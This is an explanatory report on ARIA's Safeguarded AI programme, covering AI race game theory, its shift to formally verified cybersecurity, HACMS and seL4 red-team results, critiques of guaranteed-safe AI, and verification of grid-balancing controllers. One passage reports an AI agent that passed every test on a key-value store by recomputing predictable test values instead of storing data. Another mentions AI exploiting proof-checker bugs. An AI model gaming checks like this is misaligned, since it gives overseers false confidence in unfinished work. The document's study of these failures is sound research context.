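*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that developing safe AI may bring some profit, but warns that fierce competition can distort the costs and benefits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that developers in the US and China are rationally minimising what they spend on safety to move faster. Its evidence includes the closure of safety teams at major laboratories. These closures are weak evidence of that motive, because a company can close a team for other reasons, but the incentive is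 plausible.

Others doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that states already face a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model in which the alternative to racing is that nobody builds superintelligence. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the badness of a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with zero if neither side builds. Mutual restraint is stable if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), which means a risk above 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

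This formula doesn't include commercial value. If it is roughly right, evidence about the danger and better ways of checking that rivals comply would each help an agreement more than a profitable supply-chain tool would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms could race forever if the risk was low but not if it was high, and hidden capabilities made it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances without first requiring certified systems to make money. People would continue to use current, safe AI.

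Revenue could still help a little, since governments may find it easier to sign an agreement that leaves them with a growing industry, but Dalrymple needed a much larger effect.

### ARIA gives up on consensus

ARIA's early plans for international cooperation were modest compared with the agreement in the game. In his revised thesis, Dalrymple proposed joint workshops, research visits and shared information, particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from Britain's security vetting of foreign researchers, a group that includes the United States but not China.

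By late 2025, he thought the programme had to make a difference sooner, because every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In January 2026, DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* reported ARIA's warning that economic pressure, which was supposed to help in the original theory, would drive AI deployment faster than safety science could keep up.

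In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann replaced the goal of consensus with societal resilience because she judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. ARIA now wants AI to help build secure software and hardware and more dependable infrastructure. This plan needs no agreement between rivals, since a water company can make itself safer by installing verified software even if nobody else does. Ammann still sees commercial sales as a way to spread verified systems, and she hopes that working examples will change what engineers and standards bodies think is possible.

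In Dalrymple's game, better defences can give each player more reason to race, because they make racing less dangerous. With ten years of research and a 20% share, cutting the chance of an accident from 50% to 30% turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But two players who race can then expect about 0.39 each instead of 0.28, and resilience may be the better goal if they were going to race anyway.

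## The case for starting with software and cybersecurity

Dalrymple left verified software out of ARIA's August 2024 call because researchers already believed in it, but in May 2026 Ammann made cybersecurity the initial focus of the applications track. She acknowledges that people have already verified small pieces of software, and wants to find out whether AI can help verify much larger ones.

### How ARIA changed course

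ARIA cut the machine-learning area first. It had planned to give a single organisation £18 million to run the area, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues, close to the deadline, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the skills he needed without ARIA's help. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

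ARIA then reviewed the applications track and, in 2026, dropped the second phase of physical applications. It let the pilots already under way run to their planned end and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director. Her new thesis came out in May 2026, and on 20 May ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, more than the roughly £13.4 million it had planned to spend on both phases of physical applications.

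Most of the reasons ARIA gave for the change concern the speed of AI progress, and none is a finding from the pilots. Dalrymple had wanted the applications track to demonstrate a safer way of providing powerful AI, in which a customer gets a certified system for one job instead of a general chatbot that might also help with an attack. This would reduce the danger only if high-risk dual-use AI, which can do serious harm as well as good, was not openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. If attackers can get such AI elsewhere, certifying a grid controller won't stop them, so defenders need systems that can withstand their attacks.

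The threat from AI-assisted hacking was also growing. ARIA's call for proposals cites Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After the call, on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

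Dalrymple's other reason was that feedback comes much faster in information technology. A team can write a program, prove something about it and have others attack it within weeks, while a team working on a power grid may need months just to get the data. He also expected AI companies to use verified software as training material. A proof-checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program has to be right in every case to pass. If the companies trained their models on ARIA's tools and examples, their next models would be better at using those tools.

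### Why software suits proof

A program takes much less work to model than a physical machine such as a pump, because the definition of its programming language already specifies what each instruction does. Engineers who want to prove something about a pump first have to measure it and decide what to leave out of the model.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) mentions Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in a widely used encryption library. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include secret keys.

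To rule this out, a programmer has to prove that the server never returns more than it received. If the claimed length is no greater than the real length, the server returns that many characters; otherwise, it ignores the message. The attacker is a source of Knightian uncertainty, but these two cases cover every message that anyone could send, so the proof doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will try. By contrast, nobody can list every way a drug might affect a patient.

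The specification therefore covers most of what a world model would need to cover for this claim, namely what can arrive at the server and what the server may do in response. Some modelling is still necessary because the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may introduce errors, and the processor may behave differently from its manual, which is often hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. ARIA hopes to extend proofs to the compiler and processor, since an attacker can exploit a fault in either.

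ARIA also argues that software could favour the defender. At present the defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. But if a proof confines a machine to its intended behaviour, an attack that consists entirely of sending it data has no vulnerability to exploit. ARIA calls such attacks "pure cyber", a term that excludes tricking staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with a supplier's software and spying on a chip's physical behaviour.

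ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, and that a robust defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. That figure assumes the whole problem is solved, so a few verified components would provide only a small part of it. Attackers who found the code too hard to break might also put more effort into tricking staff.

### HACMS and seL4

ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive.

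The researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. A red team of professional attackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, with full access to the documents and source code, and found serious flaws in all of them. In one test they took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

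The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the new code was memory-safe, which rules out faults like Heartbleed. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. An enemy could still block messages by jamming the radio. The red team had another six weeks to attack the new version and could not break in.

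Real vehicles nearly always contain some unverified software, so in the second phase the researchers deliberately added some to the quadcopter. They ran a camera program on the Linux operating system in one compartment of its computer and kept the security-critical code in another. A microkernel called seL4 kept the two apart. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. seL4's developers had proved that its code meets a full specification of its behaviour, enforces the access rules, and can prevent information from passing between compartments. They had also shown that the machine code matches the source code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

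This time the red team started inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight-critical functions kept working. In six weeks they never got out of the compartment. The researchers set up the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

These results are good evidence that a small amount of verified code can protect a larger system. Engineers could therefore improve an old control system without rewriting all of it. Fisher and colleagues compare this to making a building earthquake-resistant by rebuilding its foundations.

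### The cost of a proof

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers spent 2 person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and another 9 improving their proof tools. If a person works 220 days a year, 11 person-years comes to about four lines of code per person per day. ARIA's call gives a higher total, about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, perhaps because it counts different work.

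The ratio of proof to code varies widely. One hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on the same machine, needed about 9 lines of proof per line of code, while a browser safeguard with only 100 lines of code needed about 100 lines of proof per line. The difficulty of writing the specification varies too. A compiler is correct if its output does what the original program does, which takes one sentence to state. Nobody has found a similarly short description of what a microkernel should do.

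ARIA is betting that AI will bring the cost down. Its call cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, but only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Someone had already written the specifications, so the benchmark doesn't test whether AI can work out what a microkernel should do.

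In the new projects, ARIA expects teams, typically of two to four people, to build and verify a component in six weeks. At the seL4 rate, they could prove about 250 to 500 lines of code correct in that time. To verify something the size of seL4, they would have to work 20 to 40 times as fast.

### The cybersecurity calls of 2026

The May call offers about £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and £2–3 million to one independent red team. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the red team's attack and one for reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The work is due to end in November 2027. The red team has only one week to attack several systems at once, compared with six weeks in HACMS, but it can study each system while the blue team is building it.

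The blue teams have to publish their specifications, proofs and assumptions. ARIA prefers components that protect many other systems. SSH is a standard way to log in to remote computers, and one of ARIA's examples is the part of it that reads incoming data and decides whom to admit. A proof could show that nobody gets in without valid credentials, but not that the credentials weren't stolen. Other possible targets include the software that manages access to a private network, and the systems that run large AI models, where a break-in could expose customers' data or let someone steal the model.

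ARIA also wants teams to verify the proof-checkers. An AI system that tries millions of proofs may find an invalid one that a checker accepts because of an obscure bug, which a human mathematician might never come across. Every certificate from that checker would then be in doubt.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. In November, ARIA was still promising to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It had opened a rolling call for more blue teams on 4 September. The first batch of applications closed on 31 October, and decisions were due on 30 November. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody in a given round.

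### What software proofs leave out

People who would rather start with physical systems can find support in HACMS. In its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team credits the researchers with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also describes remaining vulnerabilities. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in because the specification didn't match what people wanted. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

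The vehicles were still vulnerable in ways unrelated to physics, including in the many aspects of communications security that DARPA had excluded from the programme. Draper Laboratory also found that non-experts could misunderstand the tools and overestimate the guarantees they provided.

Tests of C compilers similarly showed that a proof was reliable, but only for what it covered. Researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the researchers found none of the kinds of bugs in its verified core that they had found in every other compiler.

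A proof about the water tank controller's code can't show that the tank won't overflow, because the proof doesn't cover the pump. A team could become very good at such proofs without learning how to forecast wind power or model a factory.

The other objection is that the worst harm occurs in infrastructure, and much of it doesn't involve a hacker. An AI system with full permission to run a grid could cause a blackout by making a bad decision, and a verified firewall would let its commands through.

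Starting with software can also help protect physical systems. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires, so attackers can reach them remotely. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect such connections, and Ammann describes critical infrastructure as "top of mind" for the new projects. A guarantee about a physical system also depends on secure software. If an intruder can change the tank's 95-litre rule, the proof about the tank no longer applies. Cybersecurity is therefore a sensible place to start for reducing harm soon, but it is a weak test of whether people can model the physical world well enough to rely on the results.

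Ammann still intends to get to physical systems. She plans to move from ordinary software to programs that run on many machines at once, then to code verified together with a model of its hardware, and eventually to fields such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials. Each step would bring more of the physical world into the model. She leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that year, so any physical projects chosen then would probably have less time than the 12 to 15 months allowed for the first pilots.

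## The case against expecting strong guarantees about the physical world

Some critics expect guarantees about physical systems to disappoint no matter when ARIA pursues them. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about how an AI system behaves in the physical world. Dickson reasons that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were remotely practical, several should already exist. He knows of no such proof for any engineered system.

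Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, made a related argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann considered these the two most substantive criticisms and answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that the method deserves serious investment, without promising complete safety or claiming that it will certainly work.

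### Proofs about models

Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit in the computer could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

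Dickson adds that the real machine may differ from the one in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These measures would help against fraud but not against wear in a part such as a pump.

Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. If a model specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, it is true whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Researchers call a model sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if every truth follows from it. A safety proof needs a sound model but not a complete one.

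Engineers can get a sound model by conservative over-approximation, which means allowing for everything that could really happen, plus some things that couldn't. The water tank model does this by assuming only that the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute. A proof that covers every case in such a model also covers every real case.

### The cost of over-approximation

Suppose a grid operator has to supply 100 MW from a wind farm and backup generators. If the operator knows only that the farm will produce between 0 and 100 MW, the operator needs 100 MW of backup to guarantee the supply, although the wind may save fuel. If the operator can justify a range of 60 to 100 MW, 40 MW of backup is enough. The backup must cover the difference between the required supply and the lowest output that the model allows.

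The wider range is easy to justify because it follows from the size of the farm, but the narrower one depends on a weather forecast and on the turbines not breaking down together. However good the proof was, an operator with 40 MW of backup is 10 MW short if the output falls to 50 MW.

The cost of backup grows when a model combines many cautious assumptions. With ten such farms and 1,000 MW to supply, a model that treats each farm separately has to allow for every farm falling to 60 MW at once, which requires 400 MW of backup. If forecasters can show that the ten together never produce less than 800 MW, 200 MW of backup is enough. But the proof then depends on a claim about how the wind varies across the region, which is harder to check than the size of a turbine.

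The operator could also put a probability in the model, as with the pump's surges. If output falls below 60 MW in at most one hour in a thousand, 40 MW of backup is enough for all but about nine hours a year. Ammann therefore rejects Dickson's contrast between proofs and mere estimates, though the one-in-a-thousand figure is itself an estimate from weather records.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. In the wind example, he would presumably say that a range of 0 to 100 MW is useless and that nobody can justify 60. Engineers can investigate this for wind farms, and the answer may differ for warehouses or viruses.

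### Systems too complex to model

Dickson expects modelling to fail for most of the AI threats people worry about. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do.

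Ammann thinks a much smaller model would be enough. A virus has to get into a cell to infect it, so scientists could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair of proteins lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone, and scientists don't need to predict what it would do inside the body.

This is another over-approximation, so the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It would miss some harms too. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene editing to put a harmful sequence directly into human cells, without needing a virus that can enter them.

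Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests an even simpler check. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he says that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and the synthesiser would refuse to make anything else. He says he never proposed a machine that would work out which DNA is safe. His check is much easier to verify, but it leaves the difficult biology to the board. The paper does list a more ambitious version as a possible application, in which an AI system would verify that the risk from any given sequence was below some limit, so Dickson was criticising a real proposal.

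Omohundro and other readers also disagreed about physics in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro argued that scientists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have formal models grounded in those laws. Another commenter replied that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, often fit them to experiments, and build in large margins for whatever the approximations leave out. This sounds closer to how engineers work, but it is less of a problem for bounded systems, because engineers can test a pump without deriving its behaviour from particle physics.

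Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a rough model can be useful but not that it can support a guarantee, because the approximation had no certified limit on its error.

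Engineers can also make a system easier to model by restricting what it can do. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of a steam locomotive, which is complicated but almost never leaves its rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields and beaches. Worden also warns that a purely physical model would miss much of the harm AI could do, because that harm often depends on how people behave. Ammann partly agrees. She thinks guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on the choices of particular individuals rather than on averages over many people.

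Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because such a system needs to predict only whether one plan will work and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety model has to cover every way things could go wrong. The system's model may also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

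### Incomplete measurements

Even a perfect model is of little use for prediction if nobody knows the system's present state. Dickson notes that Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data that people still had to correct. He also complains that Dalrymple and colleagues put this problem in a footnote, where they concede that nobody can determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure.

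Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete measurements. If the water tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres, for example, the controller can stop the pump at a reading of 93 litres instead of 95. The true level is then below 95 whenever the pump runs, so the original proof still holds, and the only drawback is some unused space in the tank.

This works because the error stays at 2 litres. In less predictable systems, where errors grow, one solution is to verify only a short period at a time. In the design Ammann describes, the main controller only has to keep the system in a state from which a simpler backup controller can rescue it. A gatekeeper checks about two steps ahead and switches to the backup if the main controller is about to leave this recoverable region. A grid operator using this design would need to know how far the output could fall in the time it takes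 the backup generators to start, but not next month's wind.

Dickson had predicted that any guarantees would cover only short periods, so on this point the two sides disagree more about whether such guarantees are useful than about whether they are possible. Guarantees this short are probably enough for a tank or a factory that can stop safely. They help less when an action can't be undone, or when its effects take years to appear.

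The monitor that compares the model with new measurements gives some further protection, if the sensors pick up the problem and there is time to react. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a little unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But the objection suggests that "guaranteed" is a misleading word for a system that needs a backup in case the guarantee fails.

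### Harms nobody wrote down

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every test. But it no longer stored the data, which nobody had thought to list as a requirement. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recomputed them on request.

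A program can satisfy its written requirements and still do something people don't want, so a proof might not catch the problem. Krentsel and colleagues separate the "requirement gap", between what people want and what they write down, from the "model gap", between the model and the real world. They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has paid out a very large one. The paper is about software, which is comparatively easy to model, so its argument probably applies even more strongly to physical systems.

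The harm may also occur outside the program being verified. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To prove that, the specification would have to describe every way the program could affect the rest of the world.

Ammann responds that engineers can list the states a particular system must not enter, without trying to write down everything people value. AI tools could look for gaps by suggesting surprising cases that the list allows, and outsiders could read and criticise it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, also states that small, stable requirements such as speed limits are easier to specify.

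Narrowing the guarantee makes it easier to achieve. The water tank's specification rules out an overflow but allows a controller to leave the same water standing until bacteria grow in it. The guarantee is still worth having, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the water is safe to drink.

### Comparing guarantees with the alternatives

Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system is safe, presumably no other method can ensure its safety either.

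Hatfield-Dodds, by contrast, argues that if engineers still have to convince people that the model matches reality, they have only moved the problem. He would rather they spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But the two kinds of work overlap, because writing a good world model requires asking the same questions. The proof adds a check that no case within the model was forgotten, which is more useful when there are too many cases for people to go through by hand.

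The history of bridges gives both sides some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. So imperfect models can make physical systems much safer. Dickson already accepts models of this kind, but he points out that engineers use them to make estimates rather than guarantees.

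Dickson's hardest examples are viruses, brains and misinformation, none of which meets ARIA's criteria for a first domain. Hatfield-Dodds fairly objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when asked why guarantees matter. The first applications involve only the closed domains, where the sceptics' case is much weaker.

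### Questions that evidence can answer

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that people could check in each domain, first by comparing a model's predicted ranges with later measurements. A single drop to 50 MW would show that the wind farm's predicted range of 60 to 100 MW was wrong. But if output stays within the range for all 8,760 hours of a year, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about three hours a year, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The real uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats each hour as independent, and a calm spell lasts for many hours. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, found little direct evidence about safety and recommends that safety claims state the domain, the time horizon and the version tested.

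Operators could also count how many of their past failures involved something that a reasonable model would have left out. If the share in some industry were 80%, as Dickson's figures suggest for software proofs and Mars missions, even a perfect verifier could prevent at most 20% of the failures. If it were 10%, proofs could do a great deal of good. Engineers would have to decide what the model includes before looking at the failures, because almost anything seems easy to include afterwards.

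Dickson expects AI to get better at proofs long before it can do much for modelling, while Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models, much as they already help programmers. So far, there is better evidence of progress on proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well language models write formal models of games. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The language models tended to add rules or structure that the game didn't have.

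Those were first attempts at abstract games with no expert to correct them, whereas Ammann wants people to audit the models. A fairer test would compare the ranges that two teams of engineers can justify, one with AI tools and one with its usual methods. If the team with AI could show that the wind farm always produces at least 70 MW, and the other team could show only 60, the operator would need 30 MW of backup instead of 40.

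## Electricity grid balancing

Electricity grids store very little energy, so power stations, wind farms and batteries have to supply almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. System operators, such as the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in Britain and RTE in France, are responsible for keeping supply and demand balanced.

In his 2024 call, Dalrymple suggested several jobs that certified AI could do for grid operators. It could match supply to demand in real time, stabilise the phase of the grid (the timing of its alternating current), forecast demand or plan new lines. It could also keep the operator's model of the network up to date as people install solar panels. This would help with all the other jobs, because a proof based on an outdated model may not apply to the current network.

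### Seconds, minutes and days

Frequency control happens within seconds. Britain's alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), and large generators spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The swing equation describes how fast. For a grid treated as one large machine, it is approximately

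df/dt = f₀ × (supply − demand) / 2E

where *f* is the frequency, f₀ is its normal value and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so losing 1% of the speed releases about 2% of the energy.

If the grid's spinning machines store 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy and a power station producing 1 gigawatt (GW) suddenly fails, the frequency falls by 50 × 1/240, or about 0.21 Hz, each second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49.5 Hz, the normal lower limit in Britain, in 2.4 seconds. With half as much stored energy, it takes 1.2 seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and do not normally add to this stored energy. As these technologies replace coal and gas, controllers have less time to respond.

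Dispatch happens over minutes, as the operator decides how much each generator should produce, usually at the lowest cost that keeps the grid within its limits. Commitment, the choice of which power stations to switch on, happens about a day ahead because some large stations take hours to start. With 100 stations there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, about a million trillion trillion, although optimisation software can rule out most of them without checking each one.

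All of these decisions must maintain the power balance, in which supply equals demand plus the power lost as heat in the wires. They must also stay within line limits, because a wire that carries too much current overheats and sags. Operators add the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one component. Two parallel lines that can carry 60 megawatts (MW) each could deliver 120 MW together, but the N-1 rule limits them to 60 MW in total, because either line may have to carry everything alone. Some operators allow a brief overload while they adjust the generators' output.

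A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs of failures, so operators normally check only the pairs that seem most likely or most serious. A guarantee based on N-1 therefore leaves out most double failures, some of which have caused blackouts.

### A dispatch with a guarantee

Suppose customers in town B need 100 MW. Electricity costs £20 per megawatt-hour from a generator in town A and £50 from one in B, and the line from A to B carries at most 60 MW. The cheapest dispatch takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, which costs 60 × £20 + 40 × £50, or £3,200 an hour. If the line had no limit, A could supply everything for £2,000 an hour, so the limit costs customers £1,200 an hour.

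The operator may also want a guarantee that B never runs short of power. If demand at B may reach 110 MW, B needs 50 MW of its own capacity, because the line can carry only 60 MW. The world model consists of the line and its limit, a generator at A that can supply 60 MW, a generator at B that can produce 50 MW, and demand of up to 110 MW. The specification is that supply meets demand without overloading the line. The certificate is little more than the sum 60 + 50 = 110, which also covers every lower level of demand.

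If demand reaches 115 MW on an unusually cold evening, the guarantee no longer applies and B is 5 MW short. The operator could have prevented this by allowing for 115 MW and paying for another 5 MW of capacity, but would then have had to decide whether demand could reach 120 MW.

The N-1 rule makes the guarantee much more expensive. If the generator at A failed, no power would arrive along the line, so B would need 110 MW of capacity instead of 50 MW. The extra 60 MW burns no fuel while switched off, but someone has to build it and keep it ready. The operator would also have to add the start-up time to the model because, by the swing equation, the frequency would fall too low within seconds.

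### Why the linear model is only an approximation

The example treats electricity like water in a pipe, but the flow of alternating current depends on differences in voltage and phase between places. If a line loses no energy and both ends are at their normal voltage, the power it carries is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the difference in phase angle between the ends. Operators often use a simpler model in which the power is proportional to θ. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid still runs on alternating current.

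The DC model overstates the power by about 0.5% at an angle of 10 degrees, about 5% at 30 degrees, and about 21% at 60 degrees. It also ignores losses and assumes that voltages stay at their normal values.

Small errors in the linear model can matter when a guarantee has no margin. If the line from A loses 2% of its power as heat, only 58.8 of the 60 MW arrives. When demand is 110 MW, the generator at B then has to produce 51.2 MW, which is more than the 50 MW certified as enough. The linear model is therefore not a conservative over-approximation, and a proof about it needs an extra margin before it applies to the real grid.

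The full equations are more accurate but harder to solve. They are non-convex, which roughly means that the set of possible dispatches can have holes and dents. A program that keeps making small improvements can get stuck at a dispatch that is better than its neighbours but not the best. A convex relaxation fills in the holes and dents. The enlarged set contains every possible dispatch and some impossible ones, and a computer can reliably find its cheapest point.

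For example, the physics of a line requires that

current² × voltage² = P² + Q²

where *P* is the power that does useful work and *Q* is reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any. If *P* is 3, *Q* is 4 and the voltage is 1, in suitable units, the current must be 5. A common relaxation replaces the equals sign with "is at least", so it also permits a current of 6, which could not really occur with those values.

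A relaxation can prove that no dispatch meets the requirements, because if the enlarged set contains none, the real set within it can't either. It can also prove that no dispatch costs less than a certain amount. To check safety, engineers can find the highest voltage anywhere in the enlarged set. If that voltage is acceptable, every real one is too. If it is too high, the check is inconclusive, because the state with that voltage may be one of the impossible ones.

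### Checking a neural network's dispatch

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits. An operator may need to solve it for thousands of combinations of weather and demand, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the answer much faster than a conventional solver can calculate it. A network that is accurate on average may still predict a dispatch that would overload a line in an untested situation.

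*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu, Low and Chatzivasileiadis, 2020) addresses this with networks whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, whichever is larger. Each unit therefore has two modes, so an optimisation program can search all the combinations of modes for the input that produces the worst violation.

Suppose a single unit has learned to set B's generator to 0.9*d* − 50 MW, or to zero if that is negative, where *d* is the demand in MW. The correct output above 60 MW of demand is *d* − 60 MW, so the unit's setting falls short by 0.1*d* − 10 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, the setting is 40 MW, which is exactly right. Between 60 and 110 MW of demand, the worst shortfall is 1 MW, at 110 MW, and the line would then have to carry 61 MW. At a demand of 60 MW, the output is 4 MW too high, which is safe but wastes £120 an hour.

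Once engineers know the worst case, they can correct it by adding 1 MW to every order, which keeps the line's load at or below 60 MW for any demand in the range.

Venzke and his co-authors tested their method on grids of up to 300 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. The provable worst violations were up to ten times as large as the worst they found by sampling, which is a good reason not to rely on samples. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the range of demand, as in the example, and training the networks on a wider range than they would face in use improved the guarantees. But the method used the DC model, so the proofs have the same gap between the linear model and the real grid. National grids also have thousands of buses, and the number of combinations to search can grow very quickly with the size of the neural network.

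### Proving that the frequency will recover

Frequency control happens too fast for a person to approve each action, so engineers prefer to prove properties of the controller in advance. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from the state where it should settle. If the function's value always falls until the system reaches that state, the system must recover.

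Let *x* be the difference between the present frequency and 50 Hz, and let *u(x)* be the power that a large battery absorbs in response. If supply and demand are otherwise equal, a simple version of the swing equation is

M dx/dt = −Dx − u(x)

Here *M* stands for the inertia of the spinning machines. *D* represents natural damping, since many motors use less power when the frequency falls. Both are positive. Now take V = ½Mx², which is zero at 50 Hz and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

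dV/dt = Mx × dx/dt = −Dx² − x u(x)

If the battery absorbs power when the frequency is above 50 Hz and supplies it when the frequency is below 50 Hz, *x* and *u(x)* always have the same sign, so *x u(x)* is never negative. *V* then falls until the frequency returns to 50 Hz. The proof would hold even if the battery's controller were a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its output had the right sign.

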